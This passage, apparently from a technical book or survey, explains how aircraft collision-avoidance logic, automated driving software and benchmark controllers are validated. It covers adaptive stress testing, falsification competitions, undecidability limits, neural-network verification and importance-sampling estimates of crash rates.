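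ACAS X issues its advisories later than TCAS does. This avoids many unnecessary advisories but leaves pilots less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending very fast. In one encounter, both aircraft were moving vertically towards each other at more than 70 feet per second. They crossed in altitude before their pilots could respond, and ACAS X then strengthened advisories that now directed them back towards each other.

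TCAS had trouble with reversals. In one case, its advisories arrived just as two aircraft crossed in altitude, so obeying them brought the aircraft closer. TCAS reversed the advisories, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots reacted. They then crossed a third time, too close together. ACAS X resolved the same encounter by issuing its advisories slightly earlier and not changing them.

### Random encounters and test flights

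A search for failures can show where ACAS Xa and TCAS are each weak, but comparing their overall safety requires random encounters. In the simulations that Lee and colleagues cite, ACAS Xa reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20% compared with TCAS on the radar-based US model, and by 17% on another set of 75 million encounters. The reduction was 54% on a set of 100,000 encounters modelled on the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, in which the pilots of one aircraft followed an air traffic controller's instructions instead of a conflicting TCAS advisory.

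Holland and colleagues also used such simulations to tune the system. Over fifteen months, they went through nine rounds of adjusting the costs, recalculating the table and testing it on millions of encounters. They separated the near mid-air collisions that the system failed to prevent from those that its own advisories caused. In their last version, the advisories caused more than half of the total. They also replayed over 100,000 real encounters that had triggered TCAS advisories, to check for needless or confusing alerts.

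EUROCONTROL simulated the equivalent of about 30 billion flight hours in European airspace. When pilots followed the advisories, ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS, and it issued about 60% fewer of them. However, TCAS was slightly more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried collision avoidance equipment. EUROCONTROL judged the new system's overall benefit to be much larger than this weakness and recommended that Europe accept it.

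Katz and colleagues report that pilots flew 279 scripted encounters with ACAS Xa in two series of test flights. The flights provided data to check and correct the simulators, showed what pilots thought of the alerts, and exposed several performance problems, but they gave almost no information about how often the system fails. Even 279 random encounters without a failure would only have shown, at 95% confidence, that the system's failure rate was below about 1%. These encounters were not random, because the planners had chosen geometries in which the aircraft would stay safely apart whatever the software did.

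In a later evaluation, ACAS Xa flew across the United States for nine months in ordinary, unscripted traffic. The flights showed that the developers needed to update the logic for traffic alerts, the milder warnings that usually come before an advisory, and adjust the algorithms that track other aircraft. Neither problem appeared in the near mid-air collisions that adaptive stress testing had found. Its simulator left out the effect of traffic alerts on pilots and gave the trackers perfect measurements.

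RTCA, the American body that sets standards for aviation equipment, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and Lee and colleagues say their results contributed to the case for it. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, says ACAS Xa is the only version of ACAS X shown to be equivalent to TCAS 7.1 in European airspace. Researchers have also proved some properties of simplified models of the system and of neural-network versions of its table. The next section covers these proofs.

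### What the simulator left out

Lee and colleagues' simulator gave every aircraft noiseless sensors, and its pilots always obeyed advisories, taking exactly five seconds to respond to the first and three seconds to respond to a change. With noiseless sensors, the search could not find a collision caused by a bad bearing measurement. It also could not have found the Überlingen collision, because its pilots could fly against an advisory for only a few seconds before obeying it. Other simplifications exaggerated the danger. Real pilots often get a traffic alert before the advisory, which makes them less likely to swerve towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues also doubted whether real aircraft could have reached the starting positions in one of the encounters in which only ACAS X failed.

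The larger random simulations filled some of these gaps. Holland and colleagues included surveillance noise, and EUROCONTROL ran its safety simulations with and without it. The effect of pilot compliance is harder to settle. In 2019, SESAR, a European air traffic research programme, assessed an earlier version of ACAS Xa. Its *ACAS Xa European acceptability framework* warned that the benefits of ACAS Xa depended more on pilots following advisories faithfully than those of TCAS did. This was because ACAS Xa sometimes issued more complicated sequences of advisories, including some that might be stressful enough for pilots to ignore. EUROCONTROL later simulated encounters in which one pilot did not respond at all, and ACAS Xa's advantage over TCAS grew to about 47% in those encounters.

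These findings are compatible because EUROCONTROL tested how well the system copes when one pilot ignores it, while SESAR worried that the system's advisories might make pilots ignore it more often. A simulation cannot show whether that would happen if the tester sets the pilot's behaviour beforehand. The assumptions made about Boeing 737 MAX pilots, discussed later, show how much can depend on how pilots actually respond.

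### Later uses

Because adaptive stress testing needs only a simulator, a safety property and a model of disturbances, engineers have moved it to other systems with few changes. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) applied it to software that predicts an airliner's route. Katz and colleagues also list uses in driving and, in 2025, in language models, where it searches for unsafe prompts that still read like ordinary text.

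*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to collision avoidance software for ships. The algorithm steers several other vessels towards the ship under test, and the reward discourages abrupt changes of course that no real crew would make. As with ACAS X, the simulator hides part of its state, but the paper uses a neural network with a memory of its earlier observations instead of replaying seeds. The aircraft search must start again for every new encounter, whereas the trained network also worked in other encounters and, with further training, could be used against a different version of the software.

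## A simulated gearbox: why a search that finds nothing proves little

The aircraft search in the last section left 82 of its 100 encounters unresolved, and a longer search might not have resolved them. A simulated car with an automatic gearbox helps show why, because it is simple enough to follow in detail and researchers have tried many search programs on it.

The gearbox is one of the benchmark models of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test or verify systems in which software controls something physical. In the falsification category, each tool looks for inputs that make a model violate a stated requirement. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) describe the gearbox's two inputs in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*: a throttle ranging from 0 to 100 and a brake ranging from 0 to 325. A tool can vary both over time and press both at once. From these inputs, the model computes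 the car's speed, the engine's speed and which of four gears the car is in.

### One requirement and its score

The requirement called AT1 is that the car, starting from rest, must not exceed 120 miles per hour in the first 20 seconds. In signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time, this becomes

G[0,20] (v ≤ 120),

where v is the car's speed, G means "at every moment" and the square brackets give the time window in seconds.

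To guide a search, a tester also needs to know how close a run came to breaking the requirement. The usual measure is the robustness score, ρ. For AT1 it is the smallest value that 120 − v takes during the window, so

ρ = 120 − (highest speed in the first 20 seconds).

A positive score is the margin by which the car met the requirement, and a negative score means the car broke it. Miss distance served as the score for the pedestrian and the aircraft, but testers had to choose it specially. Signal temporal logic has a few rules that give any formula a score. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher. G takes the lowest score in the window, and F, which means "at some moment", takes the highest.

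*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes two runs. Each input is defined by ten numbers, which give the throttle at seven evenly spaced moments over 50 seconds and the brake at three, with smooth curves in between. In one run, the throttle was fully open at the first three moments and closed at the other four, and the brake was off. The car peaked at 119.6 mph while the requirement applied, for a score of +0.42, and passed 120 mph shortly afterwards. In the other run, the throttle stayed fully open. The car reached 120.2 mph at 20 seconds and failed, with a score of −0.21.

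The throttle's fourth setting, at 25 seconds, causes the difference. It lies outside the window, but a value of zero there makes the throttle start closing at about 17 seconds.

The rules for combining scores can also hide how badly a run violates a requirement. *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (Babikian, Di Sandro and colleagues, 2026) gives another requirement for the same gearbox: if the throttle and brake are within their permitted ranges, the engine must not exceed 4,650 revolutions per minute. An "if" requirement holds when its condition is false or its conclusion is true, so its score is the higher of the scores for those two possibilities. In one run the engine was almost 115 revolutions per minute over the limit, but the score was only −3.69, because the throttle stood at 96.31, which is 3.69 short of its maximum. Another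 50 revolutions per minute would not have changed the score. ForeSee, one of the competition's tools, reduces this problem by scoring selected parts of a formula and treating the rest as true or false.

### How an optimiser breaks the requirement

A search can now try to break AT1 by choosing ten numbers to minimize ρ, stopping when ρ falls below zero. Simulated annealing is one way to do this. The algorithm makes a random change to the input and keeps it if ρ falls. If ρ rises by an amount d, the algorithm still keeps the change with probability e^(−βd), so a larger β makes this less likely. When β is 0.5, it accepts a rise of 2 points 37% of the time and a rise of 10 points less than 1% of the time. Accepting some increases lets the search escape local minima.

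Any driver would know to open the throttle on AT1, but even at full throttle the car exceeds the limit by only about 0.2 mph, so the search has to push several input values to the ends of their ranges together. The table gives the competition's 2026 results for AT1 when the throttle and brake could change only every five seconds. Each tool had ten trials, in most cases with up to 1,500 simulations per trial.

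| Tool | Method | Trials with a failure found | Mean simulations in those trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | No guidance | 0 | – |
| ARIsTEO | Searches a faster, approximate copy of the model | 0 | – |
| ATheNA | Simulated annealing with hints written by engineers | 0 | – |
| ConBO-LS | Bayesian optimisation | 5 | 1,131.7 |
| ForeSee | Tree search over the parts of the formula | 8 | 472.6 |
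| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning | 10 | 30.7 |
| Part-X | Divides the input space into ever smaller regions | 10 | 30.5 |
| GLLMPro | Language model (GPT-5) | 10 | 1.0 |

ATheNA's result is the most surprising because the tool found nothing even though its engineers had studied the model and written a hint that correctly rewarded more throttle and less brake. ConBO-LS did better than its row suggests, because it shared its 1,500 simulations among all ten gearbox requirements. Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner, since no tool was best at everything.

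Someone who used only one of the first three methods would have found no failure in up to 15,000 simulations, even though the car violates its requirement whenever the driver floors the accelerator.

All the tools in a competition can miss a failure too. One of the other models is a steam condenser controlled by a neural network. The condenser's pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from the 30th second to the 35th. No entrant in 2026 found a failure, but a tool called FReaK, which did not take part that year, had found one in all ten trials the year before, after 45 simulations on average, according to results listed by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues. FReaK fits a simpler model to the simulated runs, computes which states that model can reach, and picks the input that comes closest to a violation.

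Khandait and colleagues want tools to report what an unsuccessful search implies about safety, but only Part-X did. It estimates the share of the input space that leads to failure, with a 95% confidence interval. For the requirement AT52, under which the car must stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, the upper end of that interval was zero to the precision given. Yet Part-X had found failures in all ten trials. Random sampling needed 74 simulations on average to find one, which suggests that more than 1% of inputs fail. Part-X also gave an upper limit of zero for the steam condenser when tools could choose the form of the input freely. Its intervals depend on a statistical model of how the score behaves between tested points, and here that model seems to have been badly wrong.

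### Language models as the search engine

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built LLM-Falsifier, a program in which a language model replaces the optimiser. The model's prompt contains the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and up to ten recent runs. For each run, it gives the score, the speed at several moments, and the moment that determined the score. The model replies with ten numbers, the simulator runs them, and the program adds the result to the prompt.

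Using OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, LLM-Falsifier broke AT1 and five other requirements on the first simulation in every trial. It came first or tied for first against the 2025 entrants on 14 of 21 requirements. An ordinary optimiser could break a requirement on the first simulation only by luck, because it has nothing to guide it before its first result.

Most of the advantage on AT1 came from the formula and variable names in the prompt. A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, needed 25 simulations on average when the prompt contained only numbered inputs and scores, and it failed in one trial out of ten. When the prompt also included the formula and names such as "throttle" and "speed", it succeeded every time, after 1.4 simulations on average. An open model whose reasoning the researchers could read wrote, "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." The gearbox has also been a public benchmark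 for over a decade, so it may have been in the models' training data.

LLM-Falsifier did much worse where knowledge of cars was less useful. It found no failure in two of the gear-change requirements, AT51 and AT54, although FReaK needed fewer than nine simulations on average to find one in each. Gears change in whole steps, so the score takes only a few values, and a small change to the throttle often doesn't affect it. LLM-Falsifier also missed the failure in the steam condenser. The researchers limited it to 100 simulations per trial to save money, and both it and GLLMPro used models from 2025. These results therefore probably understate what the approach can do now.

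It is also slow. Each attempt on the gearbox took about 82 seconds with gpt-5-mini, so 100 attempts would take more than two hours. That wait is reasonable for a simulator that takes an hour per run, but much less so for one that can do a thousand runs a second.

### What no algorithm can do

No algorithm can take any model of a system like the gearbox and always finish with either a failure or a correct report that there is none. In *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) studied hybrid automata, which are models that combine a finite number of modes, such as gears, with quantities that change continuously, such as speed. The reachability problem is to decide whether an automaton can ever get from its starting state to some other state, such as one where two aircraft collide. This problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer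 it correctly for every hybrid automaton.

An algorithm can solve the reachability problem if the only continuous quantities are clocks that all run at the same rate. Adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, makes the problem undecidable. An automaton with a stopwatch can imitate a simple computer with two counters, so an algorithm for reachability could decide whether any given computer program eventually halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

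The 1998 journal version of the paper also describes a useful class of systems for which an algorithm does exist. In these systems, each quantity changes at a rate between fixed limits. For example, the water level in a tank might rise by 1 to 3 centimetres a second when a valve is open and fall by 2 to 4 when it is closed. But a quantity must be reset whenever its limits change, and the system may not compare two quantities that have different limits. A car does not fit this description, if only because its speed carries over from one gear to the next.

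Mitra concludes in the lecture slides *Reachability analysis* that automatic verification of safety properties is impossible for the wider class. The theorem means that no single method is guaranteed to work on every system in that class. It does not rule out proving that one particular car is safe, especially over 20 seconds.

Testing ordinary software has a similar limit. Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, called a set of tests reliable for a program if it exposes an error whenever the program has one, and proved that no procedure can construct reliable test sets for all programs.

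No procedure can always produce a finite, reliable set of tests, as a small example shows. Take any program M, and write a second program that receives a number n, runs M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. Suppose the specification requires the output to be 0 for every n. The second program is then correct only if M never halts. If a procedure could always produce a finite, reliable set of tests, running them would show whether M ever halts, but Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program.

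Every program has a reliable set of test inputs. If the program is faulty, a single failing input is enough, and if it is correct, any set will do. But no general procedure can identify a reliable set, because that would amount to deciding whether the program is correct.

### Failures between the tested points

Random testing can become impractical long before it reaches these theoretical limits. Suppose that a run depends on five parameters and fails only if each one falls within a particular 1% of its range. The failures then fill 0.01⁵ of the space, or 10⁻¹⁰. By the 3/n rule, a tester needs about 3 × 10¹⁰ random runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. At 1,000 runs a second, that takes 347 days. With ten parameters, the number in the gearbox example, it takes about 9.5 billion years.

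Random search eventually finds any failure region with a volume above zero, because the chance of missing it shrinks with each run. But it is hard to know when to stop. A failure region that fills 0.05/n of the space has a 95% chance of being missed in n runs. More runs reduce the size of the region that could be missed, but never to zero.

A guided search can be much faster if the score falls as the inputs approach the failure. But if the score is 5 everywhere outside the failure region, no result makes one place look more promising than another, and the algorithm can only avoid points it has already tried. A grid of 10¹⁰ evenly spaced points would be certain to hit a region of this width, but running them all would take 116 days, and the tester would have to know the width in advance to choose the spacing.

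Software can easily produce scores like this. A programmer might write a rule that switches off the speed limiter for one unusual combination of sensor readings. Until that combination occurs, the limiter works normally and the score doesn't reveal the rule.

The general argument needs no assumptions about the score. For any black box that has passed a finite series of tests, there could be a second box that gives the same results in all of them but fails some other test. A search picks each test using only the results so far and perhaps some random numbers. With the same random numbers, it would run the same tests on both boxes and reach the same verdict, which would be wrong for one of them. This holds for every search method in the competition, and it would hold for a much more capable language model if the model could learn about the box only by testing it.

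Testers can measure the gaps they have left. Corso and colleagues describe one measure, dispersion, which is the radius of the largest ball in the parameter space that contains no tested point. Even with only five parameters, a million tests, however they are placed, will leave some combination of conditions that differs from every test in at least one parameter by at least 3% of that parameter's range. With ten parameters, the figure is nearly 13%.

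### When a search can be complete

To be certain that no failure exists, a tester has to know something about the system that testing did not reveal, such as that the number of possible inputs is finite. The competition tool FalCAuN, for example, allows only three throttle settings and two brake settings for the gearbox, and sets new values every two seconds. That gives six combinations at each of 11 moments in AT1's window, or 6¹¹ possible inputs, about 363 million. Testing them all would take a little over four days at 1,000 runs a second. (FalCAuN avoids this by learning an approximate model from a few hundred runs.) Testing every input would give a certain answer, provided that the simulator always gives the same result for the same input. But the answer would apply only to throttle settings of 0, 50 and 100, and a car could still fail at 75.

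*Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that if a program is known to belong to a finite set that also contains the correct program, a finite number of tests can settle whether it is equivalent to the correct one. The expected number of tests grows at most with the logarithm of the size of the set, so squaring the number of candidate programs only doubles this upper bound. Even a large set therefore needs few tests, but nobody has a list of all the programs that a driverless car's software might be.

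Tests can also rule out failure with certainty if there is a known bound on how fast the score can change. Scale each of the five parameters to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that the score cannot change by more than 1 when no parameter moves by more than 0.01. A run that scores at least 1 then rules out failure in a box that extends 0.01 on either side of it in every parameter. Each box is 0.02 wide, so 50⁵ tests, or 312.5 million, would cover the whole space if they all scored at least 1. At 1,000 runs a second, that would take 3.6 days, but with ten parameters it would take about three million years.

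Testing cannot supply the bound, since the score could drop sharply between two tested points. An engineer has to derive it from the system's equations, so the system can no longer be treated as a black box. Some systems have no bound because their score jumps. Khandait and colleagues mention such jumps as one reason for Part-X's design.

The remaining option is formal proof, which needs a model simple enough to analyse. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026), from the competition's category for formal verification of systems with nonlinear dynamics, covers six tools and seven benchmark problems. Only two of the problems involved any of the mode switching that makes a gearbox difficult.

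### Proofs about a drone's neural networks

The best-known proofs of this kind concern ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. Katz and colleagues explain that it can tell a drone to turn as well as to climb or descend, because many drones cannot climb as quickly as an airliner. The table behind its turning instructions took up more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it in less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and selects one of five instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

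In 2017 a Stanford team led by Guy Katz (not the researcher just cited) introduced Reluplex, a program for proving properties of these networks. Each network has 300 hidden units. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, in which case the unit is on, or zero if it is not, in which case the unit is off. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network becomes a linear function, and standard methods can quickly determine whether it violates the property. But 300 units can be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ ways, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex first ignores the on-off rule and looks for any violation. It then tries to correct the units that break the rule, and considers a unit's two cases separately only if the corrections keep failing. One contradiction can eliminate an enormous number of combinations.

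Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. It also proved that one network always chooses a strong right turn when a nearby aircraft is approaching from the left. It found inputs that violated some of the other properties, and a few attempts ran out of time. The longest successful proof took about two days.

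The team also showed that this kind of verification is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest of the problems whose solutions are easy to check. The proof turns logic puzzles into neural networks. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 when at least one of a, b and c is true, and 0 when none is. A single unit can compute the part with the maximum. A network can therefore check every clause of a puzzle, such as "a or b or c", and add up the results, with a few extra units to make sure that each input is exactly 0 or 1. The total can equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution.

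A verifier that was fast for every network could therefore be used to solve every such puzzle quickly, along with every other problem in the same class. Nobody has found an algorithm for these puzzles whose running time is guaranteed to grow no faster than a fixed power of the puzzle's size. Whether one exists is the open question known as P versus NP. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the ACAS Xu proofs show that particular networks can be manageable.

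A correct proof can still fail to protect the aircraft, because many proofs treat numbers as exact while computers round them. In the common 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 1. If two instructions have almost equal scores, rounding could make the real network choose a different one from the network in the proof. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic was too slow. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of MIT used rounding errors to find altered images that fooled a neural network, even though a verifier had certified it as robust to such changes. Rounding also caused a smaller problem in the ARCH competition. One team's throttle angles were just under the limit of 61.2 degrees, but the exported file rounded them up to 61.2, so the organisers' checker rejected them.

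A wrong model of the environment can be more serious. The Reluplex proofs cover only the network's choice at a single moment. Proving that two aircraft will stay apart also requires a model of how they move. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues built one for the climb and descend instructions of an early version of ACAS X. They proved which instructions are safe in which situations and found cases where the real system's choice conflicted with their result. But their basic model assumed that the other aircraft would fly on steadily. Their proofs based on it therefore don't cover the aircraft in the last section that suddenly climbed or dived as they were about to pass.

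The requirement may also be wrong. Babikian and colleagues point out that faulty and outdated requirements are a well-documented problem in safety-critical engineering, and proving that a system meets such a requirement is of little use.

### Sifakis's demand for a coverage criterion

Joseph Sifakis, who won a Turing Award in 2007 and co-wrote the study of eight autopilots described earlier, thinks the same gap undermines current claims about robotaxis. In an October 2026 interview for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (肖, 2026, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*), he argued that without a coverage criterion there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. Such a criterion would let engineers show that their tests had covered every kind of dangerous situation. He said driverless cars lack the mature theory of this kind that conventional software has.

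Sifakis was criticising companies that offer mileage as proof of safety. He dismissed an American claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident, arguing that such a figure means nothing unless the company relates it to real driving and states the weather, roads and vehicle configuration. He has an interest in the matter because in June 2026 he became chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of Caocao, a ride-hailing company that plans to have 100,000 robotaxis by 2030.

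Sifakis is right about mileage, since simulated miles on a dry road reveal little about driving on a wet one. But the comparison with conventional software overstates what testing can show for that software. Its tests are commonly required to run every branch of the program at least once, yet a branch that works with one value can still fail with another. Howden's theorem means that no general testing procedure can rule out such failures. Most of the software that people already rely on would also fail a standard that required certainty about every dangerous situation.

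One reply is that safety depends on how often a system fails, so it should be assessed statistically. Corso and colleagues describe a form of coverage based on this idea, in which testing is complete once the estimated probability of failure is below a chosen threshold with high confidence. The hidden region that fills 10⁻¹⁰ of the space then matters much less. If real conditions were spread evenly over that space, a car would meet the failure about once in ten billion encounters, which a regulator could reasonably accept. The 3/n rule gives such a claim a scientific basis without requiring a list of dangerous situations.

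However, real conditions are not spread evenly. A tiny region of the tester's parameter space might correspond to a particular junction at sunset, which some cars pass every day. The statistical argument therefore needs a model that includes every condition that matters and accurately estimates how often each one occurs. Someone still has to show that the description of the road is complete enough, which is part of what Sifakis demands. Coverage in this sense is also becoming a legal duty, as a later section explains.

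A broader reply is that a safety case can combine several kinds of evidence, including proofs about small components, adversarial searches, random simulation, track tests and the record on the road. ACAS Xa gained acceptance in roughly this way, although none of the evidence covered every possible encounter. The combination is convincing only to the extent that each part can reveal errors in the others. If a proof, a search and a statistical estimate all assume that pilots respond within five seconds, their agreement provides no evidence about what happens when a pilot takes ten.

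## Automated cars at a Michigan test site: estimating how often failures occur

Because testing cannot prove that a car's software will never fail, manufacturers and regulators also need to know how often it will. Researchers at the University of Michigan estimate the failure rate by surrounding the car with simulated traffic that behaves dangerously far more often than real traffic, then correcting the crash count for the added danger. Feng, Sun and colleagues introduced the method in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) and reported that it needs 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer tests than ordinary simulated traffic for the same precision.

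### Why rare failures are hard to count

The precision of a failure rate estimated by random simulation depends on how many failures occur. If a system fails with a small probability p in each of n runs, the estimate of p is typically wrong by a fraction of about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. A tester needs about 30 failures to get within 30% of the true value with 90% confidence, because 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre and (1.645/0.3)² is about 30.

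In Feng and colleagues' simplest experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway in ordinary traffic. It crashed 1.58 times per 10 million runs, so observing 30 crashes would take about 190 million runs. For a car ten times as safe, it would take about 1.9 billion runs.

Liu and Feng (2024) named this problem the curse of rarity in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. It arises when the events of interest are very rare and a situation has very many variables, so almost all the available data contains almost no information about those events. It affects machine learning as well as counting. Training adjusts a neural network's weights using an average over a batch of examples. If one example in a million involves danger, the other 999,999 contribute mostly noise to that average.

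Liu and Feng prove that discarding the uninformative examples leaves the average adjustment unchanged and divides its variance by at least 10^r. The rarity, r, is −log₁₀ of the share of informative examples, so a share of one in a million gives r = 6 and divides the variance by at least a million. They describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but because rarity is a logarithm, the variance grows tenfold when informative examples become ten times as rare. They assume that the discarded examples cancel out on average, and that adjustments are about as large for ordinary examples as for dangerous ones. They expect the second assumption to hold roughly at the start of training, when the network's weights are random.

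### Importance sampling

A tester can get more failures from the same number of runs by making dangerous conditions more common. If p(x) is the probability of conditions x in real traffic and q(x) is their probability in the test, the estimate is

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where the n conditions xᵢ come from q, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it did not. The ratio p/q is the run's weight. A failure that the test made 1,000 times as common counts for a thousandth of a failure. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

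Suppose that another driver cuts in dangerously on one drive in 10,000, and that the car under test crashes in one out of ten of these encounters and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is one in 100,000 drives, so a thousand random drives would almost certainly contain no crash. If the tester makes the cut-in happen on every second drive, a thousand drives contain about 50 crashes. The tester gives each crash a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, which is one in 100,000. The typical error of this estimate is about 14%. Matching that accuracy would take more than five million random drives.

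Suppose that the car also hits any unlit lorry standing in its lane, and meets one on one drive in 100,000. This doubles the true crash rate. But the tester thought such lorries harmless and let them appear on only one simulated drive in a million. In 999 out of 1,000 experiments of this size, no lorry appears, so the estimate stays near one in 100,000, half the true rate, and its apparent error is still 14%. In the remaining experiment, a single lorry crash has a weight of 10, 50,000 times the weight of a cut-in crash. It raises the estimate to about one in 100, or 500 times the true rate.

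The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many such experiments is exactly right, but hardly any single experiment comes close to the true value. It is unbiased only if q(x) is above zero for all conditions that can occur and lead to a failure. If the tester had left the lorries out altogether, even the average would be wrong.

### Training the surrounding cars

The method starts from a model of ordinary driving, which supplies p(x). Feng and colleagues built it from large datasets of recorded driving from two University of Michigan programmes. Every tenth of a second, the model gives each surrounding car a probability for each of 33 manoeuvres: a left lane change, a right lane change, and 31 levels of acceleration or braking.

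The weight of a whole drive is the product of the ratios p/q at every step, so it can quickly become very large or very small. A 13-second drive has 130 steps. If the ratio were 1.1 at every step, the weight would be about 240,000, and if it were 0.9, about one in a million. Feng and colleagues avoid this by leaving the probabilities unchanged for nearly all the traffic, which keeps those ratios at 1. At critical moments, the program picks the one surrounding car that poses the greatest danger. A neural network then sets the probability, between 0.001 and 0.999, that this car makes its dangerous manoeuvre.

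Feng and colleagues developed dense reinforcement learning to train that network despite the curse of rarity. The algorithm deletes every step at which the surrounding cars could do little to change the risk of a crash, then joins the remaining steps as if they were consecutive. They first tried it on the simpler task of controlling the eight nearest cars to cause as many crashes as possible. The algorithm deleted 99.3% of all steps, including every step of 80.5% of the drives, and the network learned to cause crashes. The same network made no progress when trained on all the data.

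The network is trained to make the estimate of the crash rate as precise as possible, not just to cause crashes. Each crash in its training data adds a penalty, which increases with the crash's weight. The network can lower the total penalty by making probable crashes common in the test, which gives them small weights. But if it also controls which data it trains on, it can lower the total by avoiding crashes with large weights, and the final estimate then leaves them out. When Feng and colleagues trained a network this way, its estimates were too low. They therefore collected the training data under a fixed rule, in which the chosen car made its dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time regardless of what the network had learned.

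### What the speed-up measures

On the 400-metre highway, the trained traffic caused 3.21 crashes per thousand runs, about 20,000 times the rate in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the estimated crash rate agreed with the rate in ordinary traffic.

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware. It drove on a 4-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility in Ypsilanti, and on the streets of Mcity, the university's test site in Ann Arbor. All other traffic was virtual. A simulator tracked the Lincoln's position and sent it the positions of the virtual cars by radio, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The software therefore did not have to recognise other cars using the Lincoln's own sensors.

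The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
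| Real car, Mcity | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The speed-up compares two kinds of simulated traffic, so it does not measure how much road driving the method could replace. It also excludes the computation used to train the network on a cluster with 500 processor cores. The gains of about a thousandfold are the better guide to what the method can do. The much larger gains on the tracks came from tests that used a simplified model of ordinary driving. Feng and colleagues adopted it because the full model would still have required around 10,000 laps, a heavy burden for a university team.

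The agreement between the two crash rates is also only approximate. Ordinary traffic produced about 37 crashes in 234 million runs, so that benchmark rate could be off by 27% in either direction. Feng and colleagues found agreement for separate types of crash too, but those comparisons use even fewer crashes from ordinary traffic.

### Newer software and a thousandfold difference

Members of the same group applied importance sampling to a newer program, Autoware.Universe, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025). In October 2026 they published a revised version, with the method in *Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) and the findings in *Part II*. They propose that independent examiners test automated cars this way before large-scale deployment.

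About 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity gave an estimated crash rate of 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 330 miles. Human drivers crash once every 330,000 miles, according to Michigan crash records. The 2025 and 2026 versions of the paper report the same number of laps, computing time and crash rate, so the later version does not provide a second measurement.

For these laps, Liu and colleagues used a fixed rule instead of a trained network. The rule multiplies the probability of each predicted collision by 3,000, up to a limit of 10% at intersections and 1% elsewhere. Without the 1% limit, roundabouts and ordinary stretches of road would take up too much of the test, since most real collisions happen at intersections.

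The laps also exposed faults that nobody had been looking for. In one small roundabout, the software replanned its route when another car edged into its path, then stopped and did not move again. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. At an intersection, the car stopped in the middle of a left turn on a green light for a vehicle facing a red one, because the software ignored traffic lights when predicting what others would do. The estimated crash rate excludes laps on which the car got stuck, although a car that stops for no reason in a roundabout could cause a crash on a real road.

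The same study includes a test more like a driving exam. The software must handle 14 tasks, such as responding to a pedestrian or turning right, and it fails a task if it has a collision in any run. Autoware.Universe passed six tasks in each version of the study, but four of the 14 results changed between versions. For example, it failed on cut-ins in 2025 and passed in 2026, but passed on merging into a roundabout in 2025 and failed in 2026, with 40 test cases each time. Results this unstable are one reason to measure a crash rate as well. A set of prepared scenarios cannot provide one because, as *TeraSim* (2025) explains, the scenarios do not occur in the same proportions as in real driving.

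Near misses may be a useful by-product of testing. Feng and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers could train cars on them, and Michigan Engineering's *self driving cars near miss driving data can expedite av algorithm training* (2026) reports on a study in which near-miss data, combined with crash data, improved safety by up to 90%.

### Crashes that the sampler misses

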